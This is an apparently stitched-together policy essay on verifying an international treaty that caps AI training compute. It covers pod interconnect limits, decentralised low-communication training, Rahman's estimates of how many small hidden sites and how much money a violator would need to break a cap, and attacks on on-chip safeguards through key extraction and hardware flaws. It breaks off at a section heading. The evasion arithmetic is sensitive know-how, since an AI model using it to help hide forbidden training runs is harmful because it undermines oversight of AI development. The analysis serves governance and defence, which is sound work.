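*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum essay, is more sceptical. Its author spent about a week on measures a government could introduce quickly, such as unplugging the cables between racks, limiting bandwidth with simple devices, erasing the chips' memory at intervals and recomputing a sample of outputs. The author concluded that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are more optimistic about the basic method, but they also say their version is not ready for real use.

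### What the limit adds to a hardware ceiling

A cap on the total stock of chips that is high enough for national inference hardly limits the size of a single training run. But if the stock consists of closed pods, the largest run depends on the size of a pod, not the size of the stock. The table assumes that chips run at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation and that pods cannot usefully work together.

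| Chips that can work together (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Largest run in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 5 × 10^23 |
| 128 | 91 days | 25 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| 180 | 65 days | 18 years | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| 1,600 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 (no pods) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.1 × 10^28 |

A country with a million chips in pods of 128 could therefore answer just as many prompts as before, but its largest possible run in a year would be nearly 8,000 times smaller. An inspector could know this without reading any code, as long as they knew the size of each pod and trusted the limit on its outside link.

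Limiting pods to 128 chips would almost be enough to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, since a pod that size would need 25 years to exceed it. The same pod could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in only three months. Smaller pods would take longer, but they could not hold the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, which is slightly too little for DeepSeek-R1's parameters in 16-bit precision but enough in 8-bit.

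Newer models are probably much bigger. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a pod for a model that the company estimates has 6 trillion parameters, which alone would take up 12 TB in 16-bit precision. The pod is a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, about 180 H100-equivalents, with 13.5 TB of fast memory. Lucid Computing proposes restricting each pod's memory and storage as well as its outside link, so that the pod could serve a model up to a fixed size and do little else. Even so, a rack of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in 65 days without sending anything outside.

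An authority that wanted to keep the low cap would have to check inside the pods too, but the checks could be much less demanding. Inspectors at a facility of 10,000 ordinary H100s would have to account for nearly every chip-hour to rule out a forbidden run. If the facility consisted of pods of 128, a forbidden run would have to occupy one pod for at least three months. Inspectors could look for a pod that never seemed to serve users. Alternatively, they could erase every pod's memory once a month, provided the owner could not quickly copy a half-trained model out and back in.

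Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a simple pairing of this kind. An exception in the AI Diffusion rule let a company in a middle-group country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. In countries he considered likely routes for smuggling, Burga would have lowered the limit to 200, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as fixed sets and bandwidth limits. The US Commerce Department abandoned the rule before anyone could try the idea.

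The arithmetic supports the exchange Burga proposed. Two hundred ordinary H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 58 days. A company with 1,700 in closed pods of 128 would need 91 days, so it could own more than eight times as many chips and still take longer to reach a forbidden run. He would not have offered the higher limit to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the security features.

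He also worried about smugglers who create shell companies, which can cost as little as a few thousand dollars each. They could use ten such companies to import 2,000 ordinary chips and assemble them into one cluster. If the chips came in closed pods, the smugglers would also have to break the hardware limit or find a way to train one model over very slow links.

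## Training spread across many small clusters

An interconnect limit restricts only the chips that have it. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues assume that each undeclared group of 16 chips works alone and would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If a hundred such groups trained one model together with no loss of speed, they would reach it in about a week.

The draft forbids this, because chips that perform workloads together count as one cluster wherever they are. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." An inspector who found one of the groups would see 16 chips that anyone may own, and the owner could deny that they belonged to a larger network.

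Lawful developers also want to train over long distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that pool chips over the internet. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND report, describes the same approach as a way around Europe's shortage of power and chips at any one site. Inspectors would know about sites of that size, but the techniques that companies and communities develop would also help a secret network.

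### How training works over slow links

Training at a single site depends on a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. *Agora* (2026) identifies these as assumptions developers have to give up when they train over the internet. Slow connections are the hardest problem. Ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take 5,000 years on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

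Low-communication training reduces how often clusters exchange data and how much they send. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites average their changes only after many steps. The researchers found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance.

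SparseLoCo, a later method, also compresses what the sites send. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. A site needs 12 bits to give a number's position and 2 bits for a rough value, so a block takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take in 32-bit precision. The site keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to a later update. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one site's update shrinks from about 290 gigabytes to about 2. At 100 Mbps, sending it takes less than three minutes instead of six and a half hours, although the site also has to receive updates from all the others.

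The copies of the model diverge while the sites train separately, and averaging them wastes some of the computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Another method divides the model itself. Each site holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next, so no site needs enough memory for the whole model. But the sites have to exchange data at every step, which makes compression even more important.

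### The largest runs so far

The table compares the main public training runs over the internet with two conventional ones. The compute figures for Consilience and Orion-100B are calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Where it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Internet, up to 112 H100s |
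| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet, about 160 B200s |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | Internet, 48 A100s |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | – | 3.8 × 10^25 | Data centre |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 6.6 × 10^25 (estimate) | Data centre |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these internet runs, in which strangers could join or leave at any time and earned rewards through a blockchain. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, but had trained on little more than half as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares the Covenant model to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

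Covenant-72B used less than 1% of the computation estimated for GPT-5 but almost half the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues. Twenty participants with eight B200s each, working in 16-bit precision at 50% utilisation, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months. But eight B200s are about 20 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to register under the draft. Covenant-72B shows that the method works on sites slightly larger than the draft permits without registration. It would be easier in one respect for a government that owned all the sites, which wouldn't need to check for strangers submitting false work.

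The Orion-100B run tested the other method. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the developers split the model across 16 sites with one A100 each and ran three copies. Training went about 65% as fast as it would have on chips in one place. Cruz calls it the largest pre-training run over the open internet, but it stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to show whether the method could produce a good model. Another company, 0G, claims to have scaled its own framework to 107 billion parameters in 2025. Both are developers' accounts of their own products.

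Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest conventional runs. At the end of 2025, decentralised runs still used about a thousand times less computation. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because small companies and volunteers can't gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, which would produce about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has cost about $30 billion, enough to build an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

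That forecast is little reassurance to anyone enforcing a low cap. A network could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP by growing to twice the size of Covenant-72B, without matching the largest companies. The shortage of chips also matters less to a government, which can buy them or take them from its own companies.

### What a hidden network would need

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI estimates how many small sites a violator would need. His simulator assumes that no site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites have ordinary 100 Mbps connections and that the run lasts about two years. It calculates the useful work as follows:

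C_local = C_throughput × η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

C_throughput is the number of operations that the chips perform, and C_local is the equivalent amount of work in a single cluster. Each η is a fraction that represents one kind of loss:

- η_H is the loss from exchanging updates rarely, usually 2% to 10%.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing them, about 1%.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is usually the largest.
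- η_act applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and compress the results that they pass along.

Another factor reduces the estimate when the model is too small for the amount of training it receives. Scaling laws imply a best model size for any amount of computation, and a small site may not have enough memory for a model of that size. After this adjustment, the simulator gives the amount of ordinary training that would produce an equally good model.

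The table shows the cheapest arrangement that Rahman found for each target. The costs cover hardware only.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Equivalent ordinary training (FLOP) | Cost | Memory per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1,280 GB |
| 10^25 | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million | 2,304 GB |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million | 2,304 GB |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million | 4,000 GB |
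| 10^26 | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion | 1,280 GB |

The last arrangement costs over 2,000 times as much as the first, but its model is only as good as one from an ordinary run 16 times larger. Training across small sites is therefore a poor way to build the most advanced models, though it breaks a low cap cheaply.

The low-cap result is also the most reliable. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, with about 20 copies and 72 billion parameters, supports the estimates at a slightly larger scale. Estimates for the larger arrangements depend on extrapolation to hundreds or thousands of copies. Rahman usually chose pessimistic values, but says the results above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain. The simulator also assumes that the violator has enough fresh training text, which means tens of trillions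 of tokens for the largest runs, and that every site finishes its work on time.

The two-year limit on the run comes from a model of how long a training run can last before it stops being worthwhile. If chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow quickly enough, a developer who starts later will overtake one who started a very long run earlier. At today's rates of improvement, the longest sensible run takes about four and a half months. Rahman expects a treaty like the one by Scher and colleagues to slow progress enough to raise that limit to 740 days. A treaty that slows AI progress would therefore give violators a reason to train for longer.

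A long run is also easier to discover, so a violator might prefer to finish in six months. In that time, the two sites in the first row would do only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of useful work, although Rahman says the arrangements would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins. By simple scaling of Rahman's figures, the violator would need eight or nine sites to reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, at a cost of about $8 million.

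Rahman models pre-training because it needs the most communication. Post-training can be easier to divide, especially reinforcement learning, where most of the computation may go into generating attempts at tasks. Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that the chips generating attempts did four times as much computation as the chips updating the model. Five groups of 16 H100s dividing the work this way could reach MIRI's limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in about 15 days, compared with 73 days for one group.

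### Adding memory to the cluster definition

The first version of the draft defined a cluster only by its computing rate. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the rate limit and still hold a large model. Fifty A100s, for example, count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. A site with more memory can train a larger model, which loses less from averaging and makes better use of a long run.

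MIRI added the 1,280 GB memory limit in April 2026 to deal with small, unregistered sites. Rahman estimates that it cuts the largest model such a site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator has to train a smaller model for too long or split a larger one between sites, and both are inefficient.

In its April announcement, MIRI said that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published seven weeks later, gives the same increase in sites but estimates that the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP rises by only about 50%. That adds about $15 million to the original $31 million, a small sum for a government. The extra sites are a greater obstacle, because the violator would need about 170 instead of 34, each with its own building, equipment and staff.

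The new memory limit does not affect the cheapest way to break the draft's cap. The two sites in the first row of the table have 16 H100s each, with exactly the 1,280 GB of memory that the rule allows. The same is true of the 4,706 sites in the last row, which already split the model between them. The memory limit therefore helps most with runs between roughly 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and would support a cap of 10^25 FLOP better than the 10^24 cap that MIRI paired it with.

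Better ways of splitting a model across sites could weaken the rule. Orion-100B's sites had only 80 GB of memory each, a sixteenth of the limit, yet together they held a model with 100 billion parameters. If that method can train good models, capping each site's memory will no longer limit the size of the model.

### Missing chips, informants and inspections

MIRI relies on three other measures to make a hidden network unlikely to succeed: initially moving chips into declared facilities, rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, and conducting challenge inspections.

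The first obstacle works only if a violator needs many chips. Rahman's arrangement for 10^26 FLOP uses about 75,000 H100s, which is 0.5% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025. Governments would have to find more than 99.5% of the world's chips before scarcity alone ruled it out. Smugglers have probably brought far more than 75,000 chips into China already. His 10^25 FLOP run takes 544 chips and his 10^24 FLOP run takes 32, and no plausible search would be thorough enough to rule out runs that small.

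A chip register is still better suited to this threat than a search for data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips mainly because low-communication training lets many data centres work together on one run. Spreading a run out wastes computation, so a violator needs more chips than it would at one site. If the chips could also prove their location, a violator would have to stop them from reporting it, and a large number of chips failing to report would itself be a warning. Most chips already in use would lack this feature.

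The second obstacle is whistleblowers, and the risk from them grows with every extra site. MIRI argues that a network would need "tens of thousands of nodes" and that technicians would visit each one, so someone would reveal it. Rahman's own figures are much lower, at 4,706 sites for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and two for 10^24.

Hardware failures give a rough idea of how many people would be involved. Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the network of 75,000 chips would have about 36 failures a day, spread over thousands of buildings. The network of 544 chips would have one every four days, and the two-site network of 32 chips would have one about every nine weeks. Technicians could fix some failures remotely, but the largest network would still need a permanent repair staff. Two people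 could probably look after the smallest.

The third obstacle, challenge inspections, has a precedent in nuclear arms control. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Missile bases are large and their locations are known, whereas 16 chips fit in an ordinary office. Random visits would almost never find them, so inspectors would need a lead from an informant, a purchase record or an intelligence agency. Once they found one site, its records and connections might expose the rest. But newer forms of low-communication training can continue when sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at once.

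Inspectors would also need the right to ask what a small group of chips was being used for, because having 16 H100s is lawful in itself. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may have to include monitoring of even relatively small data centres if the violator is a government.

Monitoring the network would help less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected low-communication training on a link they were already monitoring, but nobody would be monitoring an undeclared site. Rahman calculates that a site in a run above 10^25 FLOP would need less than 40 Mbps, which is below the average upload speed of an American household. At 10 Mbps, close to the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose between pods, the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP rises from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Governments could hardly impose that speed on every home and office, but an interconnect limit built into chips would apply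 wherever the chips were used.

Rahman rates the measures by judgement, not with the simulator. In the table, the last column shows which limit each measure would mainly support.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against a state | Limit it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Cluster threshold |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Hardware ceiling and cluster threshold |
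| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Run cap |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Both hardware limits and the run cap |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Run cap |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Run cap |

Rahman doesn't recommend the last two. He thinks the others, together with ordinary police and intelligence work, would make hidden networks detectable again. That seems reasonable for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, because auditors and foreign agencies could notice the purchases. The claim is much less convincing for a run of 10^24 FLOP, because the hardware costs less than many houses in expensive cities and the main protection is still the two-year wait.

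A violator could also combine hidden chips with declared ones. Rahman warns that recent methods can mix old and new hardware in one run, so a developer could add unregistered chips to a run that the authority had approved at a smaller size. The register would list only the declared chips, and the developer's records would list only the declared computation. Inspectors enforcing the run cap could re-run samples of the work to detect the extra computation, and so discover the unregistered chips. This would work only if the developer had brought the hidden work into a facility where inspectors could test it.

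## Which failures are independent and which defeat both layers

Two safeguards multiply their protection only if an evader has to beat both, and if beating one doesn't make the other easier to beat. A chip register and a rule requiring approval for large training runs mostly fail the first condition. The owner of a hidden site never applies for approval, so a stricter approval process doesn't stop them. A more careful chip count doesn't catch a developer who uses registered chips for a forbidden run, because the count is still correct.

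### The evader's best route

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 30% chance of training a forbidden model undetected on hidden chips and a 20% chance if it misuses declared chips. It needs only one of these routes and will choose the hidden chips, so its chance of finishing undetected is 30%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 6%, which makes the protection look much stronger than it is.

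A government trying both routes at once has a 6% chance of escaping detection on both. Its chance of finishing a model would be 44% if discovery on one route didn't lead inspectors to the other, but it would have a 94% chance of discovery on at least one route. A government that fears sanctions would therefore probably choose one route, while one that cares only about the model might try both.

Baker and colleagues make a similar point by dividing verification into four subgoals: confirming that declared models came from the declared work, checking that they obey the rules, accounting for the use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. A cheat would attack the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, so that subgoal limits the strength of the whole regime. Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of mechanisms that covers all four subgoals. By that definition, a register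 and a run cap are parts of a single layer, so combining them completes the regime but does not give it a backup.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on the misuse of monitored chips than on hidden chips. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." In the invented example, doubling the strictness of run approval would cut the evader's chance of success through the declared route to 10%, but the evader's best chance would remain 30%.

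A limit built into the chips can help more because it also applies at hidden sites. The table assumes that such a limit fails half the time, for reasons unrelated to the other safeguards.

| Safeguards | Chance with hidden chips | Chance with declared chips | Evader's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and run approval | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Register and stricter run approval | 30% | 10% | 30% |
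| Register, approval and an on-chip limit that authorities lift at declared sites | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Register, approval and an on-chip limit everywhere | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Register, approval and an on-chip limit on new chips only | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The on-chip limit halves the evader's chance of success with hidden chips. But if declared chips are exempt, the evader switches to those, and its best chance of success falls only to 20%. If the limit covers only new chips, the evader can use old ones instead, so the limit achieves nothing until those wear out.

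Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an authority tracks every new chip from the factory, it has to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. Chips last only a few years, so the hidden stock would then shrink, and the danger from it would be greatest early on. Declared chips would remain a danger for as long as the agreement lasted.

### Splitting one violation between routes

Baker and colleagues note an exception to the weakest-part rule. A cheater can commit a small violation on each route, and the violations can add up to a large one.

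If the run cap is 10^26 FLOP and a country has 100,000 declared H100s, a run just over the cap would take 10,000 H100s 117 days at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. Using only declared chips would leave a tenth of the country's declared chip-hours unexplained. Using only secret chips would require a hidden site of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find. If the government instead split the run between 5,000 declared chips and 5,000 hidden ones, training over a slow link, only 5% of the declared chip-hours would be unexplained and the hidden site would be half as large. Inspectors and satellite analysts could each decide that they had found nothing unusual.

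The authority can guard against this by adding the computation that the largest undiscovered site could perform to the unexplained computation at declared sites, and making sure the total stays below the cap. One office therefore needs to see both figures, which is a reason not to keep the two kinds of inspection entirely separate, even though separation makes them more independent.

### Estimating common-cause failure

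Engineers who assess safety equipment, for example in nuclear power stations, call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards. The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, is a simple way to estimate the effect. For two safeguards that are equally likely to fail:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that each safeguard fails, and β is the share of those failures that come from a shared cause. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and no failures share a cause, both fail together 1% of the time. If 10% of the failures share a cause, both fail together about 1.8% of the time, with 1% from the shared cause and 0.8% from coincidence.

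Shared causes of failure matter even more when there are many safeguards. The table covers the case where each safeguard fails 10% of the time and a shared cause defeats all of them.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards fail | Three fail | Six fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

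If six safeguards each failed once in ten attempts and had no shared causes of failure, they would all fail together once in a million attempts. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures came from a cause common to all six, they would all fail together about once in a hundred attempts. A seventh safeguard would then add almost no protection unless it was immune to the shared cause.

Baker and colleagues describe their six verification layers as "largely independent", but some could fail for the same reasons. Having all six is still better than having one, though it doesn't provide six separate chances of catching a cheat. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews both depend on somebody in a secret project being willing to talk or unable to lie well. National intelligence partly depends on this too, because agencies also recruit informants. Network taps and analog sensors, such as power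 meters, both need a small trusted cluster to analyse what they record, so both suffer if rival states can't agree on how to build one.

The beta-factor model is also too optimistic for this problem. Engineers estimate β from records of failed pumps, valves and switches, but nobody has such records for a treaty on AI chips. Those equipment failures also weren't deliberate, whereas a government planning to cheat would look for a weakness that defeats both layers.

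Even p is uncertain for safeguards in hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether hardware could verify an agreement between rival states at all. Optimists expect production at scale to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists call it impossible. If the pessimists are right, the on-chip limit in the earlier example always fails, and the hidden route goes back to 30%.

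### Why skilled opponents break the multiplication

The evader's skill also affects both failures. The 15% in the table of routes is a 30% chance of hiding a site multiplied by a 50% chance of defeating an on-chip limit, which is right only if the two are independent. But a government that can hide a large site from foreign intelligence probably also has engineers who can break into chips, so the chance of both is probably higher than 15%.

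Suppose half of all would-be violators are capable states, each with a 50% chance of hiding its chips and a 90% chance of defeating the cap on training runs. The other half are private groups with a 10% chance of each. The averages are 30% and 50%, which multiply to 15%. But a capable state gets past both layers 45% of the time and a private group 1%, so the actual average is 23%.

Layering therefore works very well against private groups and much less well against the states a treaty is mainly meant to restrain. Estimates based on smuggling cases or commercial hackers could greatly overstate the combined protection against a government.

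### Causes and the safeguards they defeat

The table sets seven possible causes of failure against four groups of safeguards. The entries are judgements based on how each mechanism works, since nobody has tried a regime of this kind.

| Cause | Chip register | Approval and re-running of declared work | On-chip limits | Foreign intelligence and informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state hides chips | Defeated | Bypassed | Hold on chips that have them, unless the state breaks them | Weakened |
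| Stolen licence-signing key | Holds | Holds | Defeated | Hold |
| Flaw in a widely used chip | Location checks defeated, physical counts hold | Signed records defeated, re-runs hold | Defeated | Hold |
| Corrupt or overstretched inspectorate | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated if the same body issues licences | Hold |
| Cheaper training methods | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened until authorities lower the cap | Weakened |
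| Withdrawal from the agreement | Goes out of date | Defeated | Hold until the owner breaks them | Hold |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Records at risk | Records at risk | Keys and licence servers at risk | Partly at risk |

A stolen licence key does the least damage, because inspectors can still count chips and re-run work by hand. A corrupt inspectorate, training methods that need less compute, and withdrawal from the agreement each weaken both the hardware count and the cap on training runs.

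### A government that hides its own chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines the process. Several sources of evidence for the register would then fail together, because the same government controls the police, the electricity records and the companies that must report their purchases. It also controls aircraft access, so satellites are the only physical search method Koopmanschap and Barten analysed in detail that could work without its cooperation.

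Sales records held abroad are more independent. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified project would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. These records are a useful check on a country that imports its chips, but less so on China, which increasingly makes its own and would hold the records itself. Scher and colleagues also suggest that states gather intelligence on each other's clusters before the agreement takes effect. A government that started hiding chips only when it signed would then have to explain why known sites were missing from its declaration.

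Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory even when this evidence calls for one. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it, and the inspected country has no vote. If the draft adopted the same rule, neither country could block an inspection of its own territory.

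Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors have done. But the draft gives council members the right to veto, so other parties would find it harder to treat a veto as proof of cheating.

### Stolen keys and flaws in trusted hardware

A key that a regulator uses only for signing licences can fail without damaging the register. The theft of a key inside a chip is more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If the chip uses the same key to sign records of its work, the thief can also falsify its training history. Giving each function its own key helps when someone steals one key from an office, but much less when an owner breaks into the chip, because the break-in may expose every key stored there.

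Past failures of trusted hardware suggest that authorities should expect such flaws. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack on an Intel processor feature meant to protect programs even from the computer's owner. They recovered the key that a processor uses to prove it is running genuine software, which let them forge such proofs. Intel's update corrected the flaw only on machines whose owners installed it.

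Some chip flaws can't be fixed after manufacture. In 2018, researchers revealed a mistake in the startup code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. That code is permanently written into the chip, so NVIDIA couldn't correct consoles already sold. If a treaty relied on a chip with a similar mistake, its members would have to replace the affected chips or stop trusting them.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by academics mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It also showed that the keys could undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, because an AI chip's guarantees depend partly on the processor next to it. The attack needs physical access, which Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against, but under a treaty the suspected party owns the building and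 has that access every day.

Companies lose keys too. Hackers who broke into NVIDIA in 2022 released two of its driver-signing certificates, which others soon used to make malicious software look like NVIDIA's. These were not the keys that would protect a licensing system, but NVIDIA lost them despite having strong commercial reasons to protect them.

One flaw could affect much of the world's AI hardware because NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, as Scher and colleagues note. Buying from more designers would limit the damage, but inspectors would have more designs to examine. A flaw in NVIDIA's chips would probably not affect a power meter from another company or an inspector counting serial numbers, so these are better backups than a second security feature on the same chip. Scher and Thiergart also emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that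 aren't ready.

Scher and colleagues think that current technology probably contains flaws that would let chip owners bypass monitoring. Their draft would therefore keep inspectors on site, or the chips switched off, until the technology matured. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software together, so that each can check for hidden backdoors. Such an audit can find a planted weakness but may miss an accidental one, as the companies' own engineers did with Foreshadow and the Tegra mistake.

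### One inspectorate

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, one technical body tracks chips, checks how owners use them and decides which research to restrict. It has a separate division for each task, but a single Director-General runs them all. A corrupt director, a budget crisis or a badly trained staff could therefore weaken the chip register and the cap on training runs at the same time.

The draft's main defence is that the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using their own intelligence agencies. The technical body has to give both countries all the information it receives, unfiltered. This protects against a director who ignores evidence, because analysts in Washington and Beijing would see it too. But it doesn't protect against false evidence, because if a facility's operator deceives the body about how many chips it has, both countries receive the same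 wrong number.

Nuclear inspections show the value of evidence from outside the inspectorate. Satellite images and documents supplied by member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discover undeclared enrichment in Iran. The agency also demanded a special inspection in North Korea after governments gave it intelligence about undeclared plutonium.

Independent efforts by the United States and China would not help if the two countries cooperated in cheating. Each might tolerate the other's secret project in return for silence about its own. Under the draft, no other party would initially have a vote on the council. Adding members would make such a deal harder, but each new member could also block an inspection.

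### Cheaper training

Better algorithms weaken both limits because both are set in terms of computation. If developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the FLOP, a dangerous run can fit under the old cap and needs fewer hidden chips. Approval and registration then fail for the same reason, even if no one deceives an inspector.

A sudden improvement in algorithms would be worse than a steady one, because somebody might use it before the parties knew to lower the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would reduce the two-year wait on 16 chips to a little over three months for a model of the same capability.

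Smaller runs also make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings draw about as much power as the smaller data centres, so inspectors would have far more places to check and weaker clues at each one.

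Human and electrical safeguards also work less well for small training runs. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for very large projects. They doubt that personnel-based methods or power sensors would reliably detect small-scale use of a powerful model, because few people would know about it and its power draw could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think on-chip features and network taps might still work. The same reasoning applies to a small training run, and a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s takes only 12 days. A low run cap therefore leaves fewer effective layers, and those that remain depend on unproven hardware.

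### Withdrawal

A government that openly leaves the agreement defeats both layers at once, and it no longer needs to avoid detection. Inspections end, the hardware register stops receiving updates, and nobody reviews new training runs. Foreign governments would know about the violation immediately, but they would still have to stop it.

The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to move its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the Executive Council approved, or disable them permanently. A state that wanted to build a forbidden model would have little reason to give notice. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

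A million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 28 hours, so other governments might have only a few days to respond. Firmware licences would help only if they were short. If the licences allowed another week of use, the same chips could perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP before they stopped, compared with 8.6 × 10^25 if they allowed one more day, just under a cap of 10^26.

If the chips sat in closed pods of 128, each pod could perform less than 8 × 10^22 FLOP in that week. But the owner could now open the pods and connect them, because no inspector would be there. Limits that rely on inspectors spotting tampering lose their value when a state withdraws, while limits that destroy the chip when someone tampers with it keep more of theirs.

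Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, or chips could need continuing approval from several countries. These methods would still work after inspectors left, but they would create more opportunities for abuse through cyberattacks or stolen keys. The parties could also put key data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. That option would fail for different reasons, because it depends on the host country's loyalty rather than on chip security.

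### Cyberattack on the verification system

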